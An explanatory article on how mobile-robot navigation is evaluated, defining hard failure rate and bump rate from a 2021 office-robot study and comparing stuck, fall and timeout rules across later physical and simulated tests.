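# Hard failure rate and bump rate: measuring how often a physical robot gets stuck or hits something

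## How robot navigation is tested and what success rate measures

A mobile robot is one that moves itself through a space, such as a vacuum cleaner, a four-legged inspection machine or a cart that carries medicine down a hospital corridor. Navigation means getting from one place to another without anyone steering. Researchers test it by giving the robot a destination and recording whether it arrives. The success rate is the share of runs in which it does, and most comparisons of navigation software are based on that number.

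Testers can also measure hard failure rate and bump rate from the same runs. Hard failure rate is the share of runs that end because the robot is stuck or has used up its allowed steps or time. Bump rate is the share of runs in which the robot touches something it should have avoided at least once. A 2021 study of an office robot introduced both measures under these names, and many later tests record similar measures under other names. Both add information that the success rate leaves out.

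### One episode, from start to stop

Researchers call one test run an episode or a trial. The robot starts at a position and heading fixed in advance, so that competing programs face the same problem, and then receives a goal. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) gives the recommendations of a working group that wanted to stop the spread of incompatible test rules. It distinguishes between goals that are points, objects of some category (such as a refrigerator) and areas (such as a kitchen).

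The tester can express the goal as coordinates, a picture or words. Picture goals often come with a sequence of reference images. In *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2026) drove each route by hand while a camera stored images, then had the software follow those images to the last one. A goal in words may be a set of directions, such as "leave the room, carry on to the sink and stop there."

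For the rest of the episode, the robot repeatedly takes in sensor readings and carries out movement commands. The robot tested in *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2020) had four commands: forward 0.25 metres, turn left 30 degrees, turn right 30 degrees, and stop. Other systems choose a spot some way ahead and leave the driving to a separate controller, so they make fewer, larger decisions.

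Some earlier tests counted an episode as a success as soon as the robot came near the goal, whether or not it had issued a stop command. Anderson and colleagues objected that a robot could reach its goal by chance without recognizing it, and recommended counting any episode without a stop signal as a failure, however close the robot came. The two rules can give very different results. In *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran two systems on a wheeled robot. The better one entered the goal zone at some point in 67% of its episodes but finished there in only 51% of its episodes.

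Testers choose how close to the goal a robot must stop to succeed. Anderson and colleagues suggested a radius of twice the robot's body width, measured along the shortest drivable route so that a robot on the wrong side of a wall doesn't count as near. In later tests, Kadian and colleagues required 0.2 metres, and the physical trials in *Embodied-Navigator* (2026) allowed 1.5 metres. Wang and colleagues give 3 metres as the typical value for robots that follow spoken or written directions. A robot sent to a sink that stops 2.5 metres away would succeed under the 3-metre limit but fail under the 0.2-metre and 1.5-metre limits, so comparing success rates from two tests requires checking the radius each one used.

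Finally, a run has a limit on time or commands, because a lost robot might otherwise drive until its battery died. Kadian and colleagues allowed 200 commands. The outdoor runs in *WildOS* (2026) had a limit of 1,200 seconds. Some limits are less strict. In *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026) gave their robot 250 steps to find an object but let it finish the approach if it had spotted the object by then.

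### Success rate and SPL

Write $S_i = 1$ if the robot stopped within the radius in episode $i$, and $S_i = 0$ if it didn't. Over $N$ episodes the success rate is

$$\text{SR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i .$$

A robot that wanders through every room before arriving scores as well here as one that drives straight there. Anderson and colleagues therefore proposed a second measure, success weighted by path length, or SPL:

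$$\text{SPL} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_N}{N}, \qquad c_i = S_i \times \frac{L_i}{\max(D_i, L_i)} ,$$

where $c_i$ is the contribution of episode $i$, $L_i$ is the length of the shortest route from start to goal and $D_i$ is the distance the robot actually drove. A failed episode contributes zero. A successful one contributes 1 if the robot took the shortest route, and less the further it strayed.

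Take four invented episodes, each with a shortest route of 10 metres.

| Episode | Distance driven | Stopped at the goal | Contribution to SPL | What happened on the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m | yes | 1.0 | nothing |
| 2 | 12.5 m | yes | 0.8 | scraped a table leg and knocked over a bin |
| 3 | 20 m | yes | 0.5 | took a wrong turn, touched nothing |
| 4 | 6 m | no | 0 | wedged itself under a desk |

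The success rate is 3/4, or 0.75, and the SPL is (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0)/4, or 0.575. Neither calculation uses the last column. Both scores would be the same if the robot in episode 2 had driven the same 12.5 metres without touching anything, or if the robot in episode 4 had stopped in the wrong room instead of jamming itself under a desk. Both measures need only the stop signal, the final position and, for SPL, the two path lengths. Contact can lower the scores indirectly, by knocking the robot off course or halting it, but neither formula includes contact or the reason a run failed.

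SPL is a coarse measure even of efficiency. Anderson and colleagues pointed out that a robot scores 0.5 if it takes the shortest route but fails half the time, and also if it always succeeds but drives twice as far as necessary. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) adds that pausing and turning on the spot don't lower the score, since neither lengthens the path. A robot that spends a minute pivoting in front of a chair, nearly stuck, can still get a perfect score.

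The working group listed contact with obstacles among its optional extras, along with energy use. Eight years later, Guerrier and colleagues found that evaluations of camera-only navigation software still relied almost exclusively on success rate.

Some testers count a run as a success only if the robot avoids contact. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026), an episode succeeds only if the robot reaches the goal with no collision and no timeout. In *Narrate2Nav* (2025), by contrast, testers recorded a collision whenever a person had to yield to the robot, but the robot could still reach its goal in that trial. A success rate of 70% may therefore include runs with contact, depending on how the paper defines success.

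### The ways an episode can end

Leaving aside differences in vocabulary, there are five.

- Success. The robot stops inside the radius.
- Wrong stop. The robot signals that it has arrived but is too far from the goal. In three of 60 trials in *AgenticJevNav* (2026), the robot declared its task complete about 1.83 metres from the target, when the limit was 1.6.
- Stuck. The robot can't proceed. The testers in *MetricNet* (2025) ended a run when the robot could not recover within 10 seconds.
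- Timeout. The steps or the time run out. Wang and colleagues often saw robots pass through the correct area and keep driving until they hit the step limit.
- Human intervention. Somebody stops the robot, moves it or takes over the controls. *Embodied-Navigator* counts an emergency stop or a safety takeover as a failure. An intervention need not end the episode, though: in *WildOS*, when the robot had dithered for more than 60 seconds, the operator drove it about 5 metres along the right branch and handed control back.

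Chua and colleagues show how much a breakdown of outcomes like this adds to the success rate. They sent Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, to look for objects on a university floor. Spot succeeded in 30 of 66 trials, a success rate of 0.455. Of the other 36 trials, 15 ended with a stop at the wrong object, 14 timed out, five ended when the robot entered an area the experimenters had put off limits, and two ended when the operator hit the emergency stop.

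A run in which the robot is effectively stuck can be recorded as a timeout. In tight passages between desks, Spot's planning software sometimes failed to produce a route because a turn left as little as 20 millimetres of clearance. Chua and colleagues name this as one cause of the timeouts.

Contact can happen under any of the five outcomes. A robot can scrape a door frame and then succeed, or scrape it and then stop in the wrong place. A stuck robot is often pressed against whatever is holding it. Kadian and colleagues capped collisions at 40 per episode to protect their robot, because they had found that a robot with more than 40 was typically stuck. A robot can also bump along a corridor until time runs out, or hit something just before an operator presses the stop button.

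Some testers, including Wang et al. and Guerrier et al., end a run at the first collision. This keeps the count simple and limits damage to the furniture, but it doesn't show whether the robot would have recovered or how many more things it would have hit.

Two robots could each run 100 episodes and succeed in 70. The first never touches anything, and in all 30 of its failures it stops a metre or so short of the goal. The second gets stuck in 12 episodes and times out in 10, and an operator has to halt it in the other eight failures. It also hits something in 40 of its episodes, 25 of which end in success. Both robots have a success rate of 70%, and they have the same SPL if their routes were equally direct. But the first has a hard failure rate and a bump rate of 0%, while the second has a hard failure rate of 22% and a bump rate of 40%. The first robot needs to detect more accurately when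 it has reached the goal. The second shouldn't be in a building with people in it, at least if one accepts the minimal requirement in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) that a robot should not harm people while operating.

In real tests, success rate can also rise without a drop in collision failures. *NavWAM* (2026) ran three navigation programs from the same 24 starting points and labelled each failure as drift (the robot wandered off) or collision, which included safety stops by the operator. One program succeeded four times and failed 20 times, 13 by drift and seven by collision. Another succeeded 14 times and failed 10 times, three by drift and seven by collision.

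### Simulated and physical tests

Most of this testing happens in simulation, where a program steers a virtual robot through a computer model of a building. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reasons: simulation is safe and cheap, it can run many robots at once and faster than real time, and it can repeat an experiment exactly, which is never quite possible in the physical world. According to the survey *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), simulation is commonly used during development and real robots for validation.

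Kadian and colleagues tested nine navigation programs on a physical robot in three room layouts, with five routes per layout and three repeats of each, for a total of 405 episodes. Each episode took about six minutes, so the testing took 40.5 hours, or five working days, and safety guidelines required a person to watch throughout. The same evaluation took under a minute in a simulation built from a scan of the rooms.

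Testing a physical robot takes work beyond the driving itself. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) reports 600 test cases in simulation but only 60 on the robot, each run once. Every physical run needed manual setup, battery monitoring and a reset, and after each recharge the robot had to complete two ordinary laps before testing could resume. Testing in a realistic setting takes even more work. *An Experimental Protocol for Benchmarking Robotic Indoor Navigation*, by Sprunk, Röwekämper and colleagues, proposes twelve loops through a real building to represent a year of operation. Helpers move chairs, block the corridor and stage a gathering of 20 to 30 people on a set schedule, and a second, standard robot then drives the same course for comparison.

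The success rate also depends on which trials count. In *Embodied-Navigator*, the testers repeated a trial only if they confirmed from the logs that it had a mechanical or equipment fault unrelated to navigation. They counted every other failure. Without such a rule, a tester could rerun difficult trials and raise the success rate even though the robot had not improved.

Physical testing is useful because simulated scores can mislead. Kadian and colleagues found that nearly all nine programs they tested succeeded almost every time under the simulator's original settings, but their success on the real robot varied widely, partly because the simulated robot could slide along walls that stop a real one. Wang and colleagues report that the weaker of their two systems succeeded 61% of the time in simulation and 22% on the physical robot. That gap partly reflects different environments, since the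 standard benchmark used in simulation consists mostly of homes and the physical trials included libraries, cafés and a garden. But the physical robot also collided in 51% of its episodes, and each collision ended the run.

SPL is harder to measure in a real building than in simulation because it requires the true shortest route, which a simulator can compute from its model of the building. Chua and colleagues had no such model of their test site, so they did not report SPL.

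Bumps are hard to count because the supervisor is there to prevent them. In two of Chua and colleagues' trials, the robot's camera did not detect a glass wall, the software planned a path through it, and Spot's built-in collision detection did not react. The operator ended both trials before the robot reached the glass. Neither trial included a bump, though both very probably would have if the operator had not intervened.

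## The 2021 study that defined the two rates

Bigazzi, Landi and colleagues (2021), a computer vision group at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, defined hard failure rate and bump rate in *Out of the Box*. The study's main purpose was to test whether navigation software trained entirely in simulation would still work on a cheap robot in an ordinary office. The group used a LoCoBot, a small wheeled research robot with a single camera that records both colour and distance.

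Kadian and colleagues had already run simulator-trained programs on the same kind of robot, but in rooms that were easy to navigate. The floor was even, the obstacles were large boxes, and there were no doorways. They had also scanned the rooms so that the simulation would match. Bigazzi and colleagues had in mind a research group, perhaps from another field, that needs a robot to get around but cannot make such a scan. They used three offices and the corridor connecting them. These spaces had desks, office chairs and cupboards, and gaps between the floor tiles made the robot's movements less accurate. The software had no model of the building in advance, and the testers cleared its memory after every run.

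### Training the robot not to lean on walls

The software builds a map as the robot moves. It uses each camera image to estimate which 5-centimetre squares of floor ahead are free or occupied, then adds the result to a larger map of everywhere the robot has been. A route planner picks a point at most 25 centimetres along the way to the goal, and a trained component chooses the next movement, either 25 centimetres forward or a 15-degree turn. If the map later shows an obstacle at the chosen point, the planner picks another.

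The group trained that last component by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. The training used 6.5 million frames of experience in Habitat, a simulator, with 3D scans of real buildings. Bigazzi and colleagues give the reward at step $t$ as

$$r_t = d_t - d_{t-1} - \alpha \cdot \text{bump}_t ,$$

where $d_t$ is the straight-line distance to the next point on the route, $\text{bump}_t$ is 1 if the simulated robot has hit something and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty for hitting it.

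The two distance terms in the printed formula appear to be the wrong way round. The reward is supposed to encourage the robot to get closer to its goal, but if the distance falls from 0.25 metres to 0.05, the formula gives −0.20. Swapping the terms gives +0.20. This is almost certainly a misprint, because a program trained on the printed formula would have learned to drive away from its goals, and this one reached most of them. *Autonomous Embodied Agents* (Bigazzi, 2023), a doctoral thesis with a chapter on the same study, prints the formula the same way but uses the expected order for a closely related program.

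The penalty alone seems not to have been enough. During training the simulated robot tended to run into obstacles instead of going round them, because Habitat let it slide along whatever it touched, a flaw that Kadian and colleagues had found earlier. Suppose the robot drives into a wall at an angle and slides 0.15 metres closer to its next point. With the distance terms in the right order, it earns $0.15 - \alpha$, which is still a gain if $\alpha$ is below 0.15. (Bigazzi and colleagues don't give its value.)

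The group therefore changed the simulation so that a robot in contact with an obstacle could not move forward. A robot that keeps pushing against a wall now earns $-\alpha$ and makes no progress, so it has to turn towards open space first, as it would in a real room. According to Bigazzi and colleagues, the final program was more cautious about collisions. They tested only that version in the offices, so we can't tell from their results how much the blocking reduced bumps on the real robot.

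They also adjusted the simulation to match the LoCoBot's hardware. They lowered the simulated camera from 1.25 metres to 0.6, narrowed the distance sensor's horizontal view from 90 degrees to 57, and halved its range to 5 metres. They added noise to the simulated images and, on the real robot, filled in missing distance readings.

Another of these adjustments may have affected the bump rate. The group narrowed the range of heights at which something counts as an obstacle from 0.2–1.5 metres to 0.3–0.6 metres. If the software treats anything lower than 0.3 metres as floor, it may have left the feet of an office chair or a person's shoes off its map. Bigazzi and colleagues don't report what the robot hit, so this is a guess.

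### The test and the definitions

The group laid out five paths, A to E. Path A stays in one room, and the other four lead out of the room where the robot starts. On each path, the testers changed the conditions between trials by adding or moving obstacles, or by having people sit or stand in the room. They ran 50 trials in more than 10 hours of testing.

People also steered the robot along each path by remote control, to provide a standard of comparison.

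| Path | Length | Time with a human driver | Steps with a human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.80 m | 124 s | 23 |
| B | 6.75 m | 239 s | 45 |
| C | 5.95 m | 223 s | 43 |
| D | 6.55 m | 217 s | 42 |
| E | 4.20 m | 227 s | 33 |

These times work out at 2 to 3 centimetres a second, counting any pauses between commands. This was a very slow robot.

An episode succeeded if the robot sent a stop signal within 0.2 metres of the goal, a distance equal to the radius of its base. This was stricter than the 2018 working group's suggestion of twice the body width, which would have allowed about 0.8 metres.

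Bigazzi and colleagues define the hard failure rate as the fraction of episodes that end because the robot gets stuck and can't proceed, or because the episode exceeds 300 steps. For the bump rate, they set a yes/no flag for each episode to show whether the robot bumped into an obstacle, and averaged the flags. Write $H_i = 1$ if episode $i$ ended in hard failure and $B_i = 1$ if it included a bump, with 0 otherwise. Over $N$ episodes,

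$$\text{HFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_i , \qquad \text{BR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} B_i .$$

An episode with one light touch counts the same as one with twenty collisions. The definitions don't specify how long a robot must be motionless before it counts as stuck, or whether a sensor or a person set the bump flag.

The 300-step limit was generous enough that a robot that timed out was not merely slow. At the robot's usual pace of a little over five seconds per step, 300 steps take about 26 minutes. The limit was also more than six times the number of steps the human driver needed on path B, the path that took the driver the most steps.

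The group also changed SPL to compare numbers of steps instead of distances, so a robot loses points for turning back and forth on the spot.

### The results

Bigazzi gives the same results in the thesis as in the 2021 paper. In the table, "relative to human" means that 1.0 matches the human driver and lower values are worse. Times and steps are averages and are least certain on path E, where the standard errors are about 162 seconds and 30 steps.

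| Path | HFR | BR | SR | SPL | Time | Steps | Time relative to human | Steps relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.718 | 176 s | 32.70 | 0.718 | 0.717 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.8 | 0.711 | 274 s | 51.67 | 0.879 | 0.880 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.5 | 0.205 | 631 s | 123.44 | 0.372 | 0.374 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.5 | 0.318 | 344 s | 65.67 | 0.657 | 0.645 |
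| E | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.060 | 723 s | 135.17 | 0.38 | 0.290 |
| Overall | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.402 | – | – | 0.617 | 0.608 |

Path length doesn't explain the differences. The robot did well on path B, the longest, but nearly always failed on path E, the second shortest. To complete path E, it had to leave one room and enter another through the next door on the same side of the corridor. Bigazzi and colleagues explain that the robot took the shortest route, close to the wall, and from that angle its camera couldn't pick out the second doorway properly.

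On path A, the robot succeeded in every run but still hit something in 30% of them. Paths B, C and D all had a hard failure rate of 0.10, but their bump rates ranged from 0.22 to 0.89. Evidently, a robot can touch obstacles in most of its runs and still rarely get stuck. However, each path had so few trials that one more hard failure on path B would have doubled its rate, and the confidence intervals around all these figures are wide.

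### Working back to the number of runs

Bigazzi and colleagues report rates, not counts, but we can infer most of the counts from their table, as we do below.

The 50 trials were very probably split into ten on each of the five paths, since every success rate and hard failure rate is a multiple of one tenth. That gives 10 + 8 + 5 + 5 + 2 = 30 successes and 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 7 hard failures. The other 13 trials were presumably wrong stops.

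The bump rates for three of the paths, 0.22, 0.78 and 0.89, are 2/9, 7/9 and 8/9 rounded, even though each path had ten trials. Each of those three paths had one hard failure, so the group seems to have left hard failures out when it calculated the bump rate.

The average step counts support this. The robot takes a whole number of steps, so the average multiplied by the number of runs should be a whole number, apart from rounding. On path B, 51.67 times ten is 516.7, which isn't a whole number, but 465 steps over nine runs gives the printed average. The printed averages for paths C and D also match nine runs, with totals of 1,111 and 591 steps. On path E, where four of the ten trials were hard failures, 811 steps over six runs gives 135.17.

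On this reading, the robot bumped into something in 3 runs on path A, 2 on B, 7 on C, 8 on D and 6 on E. That makes 26 of the 43 runs that didn't end in hard failure, or 0.60, which matches the published overall rate. Averaging the five path rates would have given 0.64.

| Path | Successes | Wrong stops | Hard failures | Runs with a bump, leaving out hard failures | Successes with a bump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
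| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 10 | 3 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 9 | 1 or 2 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 1 | 7 of 9 | 3 to 5 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 1 | 8 of 9 | 4 or 5 |
| E | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 |
| All | 30 | 13 | 7 | 26 of 43 | 13 to 17 |

The last column follows from the others. On path C, for example, seven of the nine runs included a bump and only four were wrong stops, so at least three successful runs included a bump. Across all paths, the robot hit something in 13 to 17 of the 30 successful runs behind the headline success rate of 60%, or about half of them (43% to 57%).

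The bump rate over all 50 trials depends on how many of the seven hard failures involved a bump. It ranges from 26/50, or 0.52, if none did, to 33/50, or 0.66, if all did. The true rate is probably closer to 0.66, since a stuck robot is often pressed against an obstacle.

Leaving out hard failures can also make a bad robot look good. If a robot jams itself against furniture in 40 of 100 runs and touches nothing in the other 60, its bump rate is 40% by the written definition but 0% if the calculation leaves out hard failures. The written definition is better, but anyone comparing a new robot with the 2021 figures needs to know which calculation they are using.

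The omission also affects the step averages. On path E, if the robot had used all 300 steps in each of the four hard failures, its average over ten trials would have been about 201 steps instead of 135.

### Why the robot stopped in the wrong place

Of the 20 failed trials, 13 were wrong stops. The hard failure rate of 0.14 does not count these, so it is much lower than the robot's overall failure rate.

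Bigazzi and colleagues blame the failures on the lack of a map, which meant the robot had to explore before it could plan a route to another room, and on goals that were close in a straight line but on the other side of a wall. They suggest giving the robot a map and splitting journeys between rooms into shorter stages. Both problems would make a robot wander or get stuck, but neither obviously explains why it would signal that it had arrived when it hadn't.

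Errors in the robot's estimate of its own position might explain some of the wrong stops. Bigazzi and colleagues' LoCoBot tracked its position by measuring how far its wheels had turned, which they found more reliable than the trained position estimator they had started with. An error of more than 20 centimetres would be enough to turn a success into a wrong stop. Kadian and colleagues had found that errors from the onboard motion sensors built up significantly on this type of robot as it constantly stopped and started, so they added a laser scanner, which located the robot to within about 7 centimetres.

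Bumps could have made this worse, because a wheel that spins while the robot is pressed against a desk records movement that never happened. The counts are compatible with this. The robot made no wrong stops on path A, where bumps were uncommon, and 12 on paths C, D and E, where 21 of the 24 runs without a hard failure included a bump. But those paths were also harder in other ways, and the paper doesn't report how far from the goal the robot stopped or whether it had bumped into something first. If bumps caused some of the wrong stops, reducing bumps would also have raised the success rate.

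### Performance measures, not safety measures

Bigazzi and colleagues offered the two rates as measures of how well the robot navigated, alongside success rate, SPL, steps and time. They didn't argue that either one measures safety. They don't mention bumps when discussing what went wrong, even though the robot hit something in more than half of its trials with people in some of the rooms. Their chart of the main results includes the bump rate but leaves out the hard failure rate. They judged the overall results satisfying, which is reasonable for a study of whether simulator training carries over to a real building but wouldn't suit an evaluation of a robot meant to work among people.

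Apart from Bigazzi's thesis, no later study seems to report both the hard failure rate and the bump rate under those names. Even the thesis doesn't report them for a later test in which a LoCoBot explored a real environment. Bigazzi writes that the robot explored without getting stuck or bumping into obstacles, but gives no figures.

The measures are common under other names, and some later researchers connect them with safety. *TANGO* (2026), a study of humanoid robots in cluttered spaces, reports a collision rate for each set of episodes and presents it as a measure of physical safety. *NavVerse* (2026), a set of 10,000 simulated indoor-to-outdoor navigation tasks, also lists collision rate under safety, along with the robot's average distance from obstacles and a measure of whether it stays on suitable ground.

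*OpenFrontier* (2026) has the closest match to hard failure. It sorts an object-finding robot's failures into three kinds: false positives, reaching the step limit, and getting stuck. False positives correspond roughly to wrong stops, and the other two correspond to hard failures. Both end when the steps run out, but a robot in the step-limit category never found the object, while a stuck robot found it and couldn't get to it. Better object recognition would help in the first case and better route planning in the second. The 2021 paper doesn't make this distinction, so its seven hard failures could be robots wedged against furniture, robots still looking for a door after 300 steps, or some of each.

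## Hard failure: when a robot counts as stuck

Bigazzi and colleagues count both running out of steps and getting stuck as hard failures, but they give a number only for the step limit. Later testers have chosen thresholds for being stuck, but these differ so much that the same run can succeed in one test and fail in another.

### Six problems that can stop a robot

A robot that isn't getting anywhere may have one of these problems:

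- It is wedged. A desk or a chair leg holds it in place.
- It repeats a useless motion. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, tested NaVid, a program that follows written directions using video. In 70% of episodes, it tended to turn on the spot near the goal for more than 25 steps before stopping.
- It freezes in front of people, because its planning software finds no route past them that it rates as safe.
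- It has fallen over.
- Its own safety stop has halted it. Many robots stop their motors when a sensor detects something too close. If that thing is a table leg, the robot may stay there until a person resets it.
- It is merely slow.

Under the written definition, a robot is stuck if it can't proceed because it is wedged, has fallen or is held by its safety stop. A robot that spins, freezes or moves too slowly could still proceed, so it counts as a hard failure only if it runs out of time. A hard failure rate of 10% could come entirely from slow robots, which may only need a longer time limit, or entirely from humanoids falling over, which could hurt someone.

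### A closed door, a late escape and a rescue

A delivery robot that waits at a closed door succeeds if somebody opens the door in time and the robot goes on to reach its goal. Otherwise, the robot times out and the episode is a hard failure, even though waiting may have been the best thing it could do. Because the hard failure rate counts failures whether or not the robot was at fault, it is useful to a hospital that wants to know how often its medicine will fail to arrive, but it is an unfair measure of navigation skill.

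Waiting isn't always correct, either. Francis and colleagues describe people and robots getting stuck at a doorway because each waits for the other to go through. They argue that a robot should sometimes take the initiative, for example by suggesting that the person go first.

If a robot jams against a chair but works itself free after two minutes, this isn't a hard failure, provided that nobody ended the run in the meantime, because the robot could still proceed. For the 2021 robot, two minutes was only about 23 of the 300 steps allowed. But under the 10-second rule in *MetricNet*, the jammed robot would have failed. It seems best to let such a run continue and report the lost time separately.

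A rescue just before the limit is harder to classify. Say a robot has circled a room for 290 of its 300 steps when the operator picks it up. Strictly, an intervention ended the episode, so the hard failure rate doesn't change. But a tester who always stepped in at step 290 would never record a timeout. To prevent this, the tester could count a rescue as a hard failure if the robot was already stuck or could no longer have reached the goal. The 2021 robot moved 25 centimetres per forward step, so with ten steps left it couldn't have reached a goal more than 2.5 metres away.

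### The thresholds in use

Wang, Xia and colleagues built VLN-PE, a simulator for testing walking and wheeled robots that follow written directions. They count a robot as stuck if its position changes by less than 0.2 metres and its heading by less than 15 degrees for 50 steps.

Gong, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *FLUX*, count a robot as stuck much sooner. In their simulated tests, some of which include walking pedestrians, an episode ends as stuck if the robot moves less than 0.1 metres for more than two seconds, and as a timeout after 120 seconds.

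Francis and colleagues recommend three measures. "Timeout" records whether the robot ran out of time before reaching its goal. "Failure to progress" counts the times it went a set period without getting closer to the goal, so one run can include several. "Stalled time" adds up the seconds in which the robot's speed was below a threshold. They leave the time limits and speed threshold to the tester, who should choose them to fit the setting and publish them.

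The terms also vary between papers. Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Localizability-Enhanced Navigation in Dynamic Human Environments*, report a "stuck rate" that counts only episodes that exceed the maximum length, which most people would call a timeout rate.

A threshold that suits one robot can be badly wrong for another. The 2021 robot averaged 2 to 3 centimetres a second even with a human driver, or 4 to 6 centimetres in two seconds. It would have counted as stuck almost as soon as it set off under the two-second rule, but only after more than four minutes without moving under the 50-step rule.

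The following invented run shows how the rules differ. The robot starts 12 metres from its goal and carries out one command per second.

| Time | What the robot does | Distance left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 s | drives | 8 m |
| 10–14 s | stands still while a pedestrian crosses | 8 m |
| 14–24 s | drives | 5 m |
| 24–84 s | is wedged between two chairs, swinging 40 degrees left and right | 5 m |
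| 84–94 s | gets free and drives | 2 m |
| 94–154 s | stands still at a closed door | 2 m |
| 154–160 s | drives through the open door and stops at the goal | 0 m |

The values for the measures from Francis and colleagues are also invented.

| Rule | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Step limit, Bigazzi and colleagues | more than 300 steps | success at step 160 |
| Stuck, Wang, Xia and colleagues | less than 0.2 m and 15° of change for 50 steps | stuck at 144 s, at the door |
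| Stuck, Gong and colleagues | less than 0.1 m for more than 2 s | stuck just after 12 s, while the pedestrian crosses |
| Timeout, Gong and colleagues | more than 120 s | timeout at 120 s, if the run had lasted that long |
| Failure to progress, Francis and colleagues | not 0.5 m closer within 40 s | two failures, at 64 s and 134 s |
| Stalled time, Francis and colleagues | speed below 0.05 m/s | 124 s |
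| Timeout, Francis and colleagues | 300 s | none |

The robot had real trouble only once, between the chairs. The 50-step rule misses this because the robot kept changing its heading, but later counts the robot as stuck while it waits at the door. The two-second rule ends the run because the robot let somebody pass. The failure-to-progress rule detects the trouble between the chairs, but it also counts the robot as stuck at the door.

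The two-second rule could also affect what a robot learns. Gong and colleagues used simulated crowds for training as well as testing. The program gained 20 points for reaching the goal and lost 2 for getting stuck, or half a point per metre of remaining distance for a timeout. If the two-second rule applied in training too, pausing longer than that for a pedestrian would have lost the program 2 points and ended the run. The simulated pedestrians walk at 1.1 metres a second and sometimes stop to look around, while the robot can't exceed 0.5, so a pause of more than two seconds will often be sensible.

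### Falls and stuck robots in VLN-PE

Older simulators for robots that follow directions move the robot from place to place without modelling its body, so it can't trip or fall over. VLN-PE also simulates the body, and includes two humanoids, a four-legged robot and a small wheeled one. A trained controller turns commands such as "forward" into steps or wheel movements. The buildings are mostly 3D scans of real ones. Its developers repaired holes in the scanned floors where a leg could get caught, and left out routes with stairs because the walking controller couldn't handle them reliably.

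In VLN-PE, a robot has fallen if it tilts more than 15 degrees sideways or 35 degrees forwards or backwards, or if its centre of mass drops too close to its feet. Wang, Xia and colleagues report falls separately from stuck episodes.

The table gives results for the Unitree H1, a humanoid 1.8 metres tall, in buildings that were not part of the programs' training. The DualVLN figures come from *Ground Slow, Move Fast* (Wei, Wan and colleagues, 2025), and the rest come from the original study. The last column is calculated from the published averages, assuming at most one fall per episode.

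| Program | Success | Fell | Stuck | Average distance | Falls per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaVid | 22.4% | 8.6% | 0.5% | 7.1 m | 1.2 |
| RDP | 22.0% | 18.8% | 4.6% | 11.8 m | 1.6 |
| CMA, fine-tuned | 23.3% | 18.6% | 4.8% | 8.6 m | 2.2 |
| VLMaps (200 episodes) | 20.0% | 23.0% | 0.0% | 15.7 m | 1.5 |
| DualVLN | 51.6% | 12.3% | 2.2% | 10.1 m | 1.2 |

NaVid, RDP and CMA have almost the same success rate, but NaVid fell in less than half as many episodes as either of the others. Wang, Xia and colleagues suggest that a large model's general knowledge of the world helped NaVid avoid falls and dead ends. Part of the gap is due to NaVid walking less, which gave it fewer chances to fall. It fell in 54% fewer episodes than RDP, but only about 24% less often per metre. DualVLN fell as often per metre as NaVid, although it fell in more episodes.

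Small differences in fall rate between these programs may not mean much. Wei and colleagues list a fall rate of 24.6% for RDP, compared with 18.8% in the original study, and don't explain the difference.

A robot can also have a low stuck rate and still perform badly. In a scanned laboratory, NaVid kept turning, travelled 1.44 metres on average and succeeded in 5.8% of episodes. Its stuck rate was zero, presumably because its heading kept changing. A program that chose commands at random also had a stuck rate of zero in the unseen buildings, where it travelled 11 centimetres on average. It probably chose "stop" long before reaching 50 steps.

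VLN-PE can also switch off the physics and place the robot directly at each new position, a setting called flash control. With flash control, CMA's fall rate and stuck rate both dropped to zero. DualVLN succeeded in 63.6% of episodes with flash control, 12 percentage points more than when the robot had to walk. *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) uses flash control to test route planning separately from walking. This is reasonable, but a success rate obtained this way doesn't measure how often the robot would fall while walking.

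VLN-PE compares body types by success rate. A version of CMA trained in an older simulator succeeded in 16.0% of episodes on the humanoid, 11.0% on the wheeled robot and 4.7% on the four-legged one. Wang, Xia and colleagues attribute the four-legged robot's low rate to its low camera, about half a metre off the ground. After training on data from all three body types as well as the older simulator, CMA reached 26.9% on the humanoid, 20.0% on the wheeled robot and 23.8% on the four-legged one.

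*HumanoidVLN* (Pham, Dao and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, compared fall rates on different bodies by running four programs on four simulated humanoids, with 933 episodes for each pairing. With one program, NaVILA, the H1 fell in 71.0% of episodes, the smaller Unitree G1 in 7.9%, and two unnamed robots in 2.7% and 7.0%. With the other programs, the H1 fell in 27% to 65% of episodes, and the other robots never fell in more than 10%. The body and its walking controller evidently matter a great deal, but so does the program, since the H1's fall rate ranged from 27% to 71% across the four programs.

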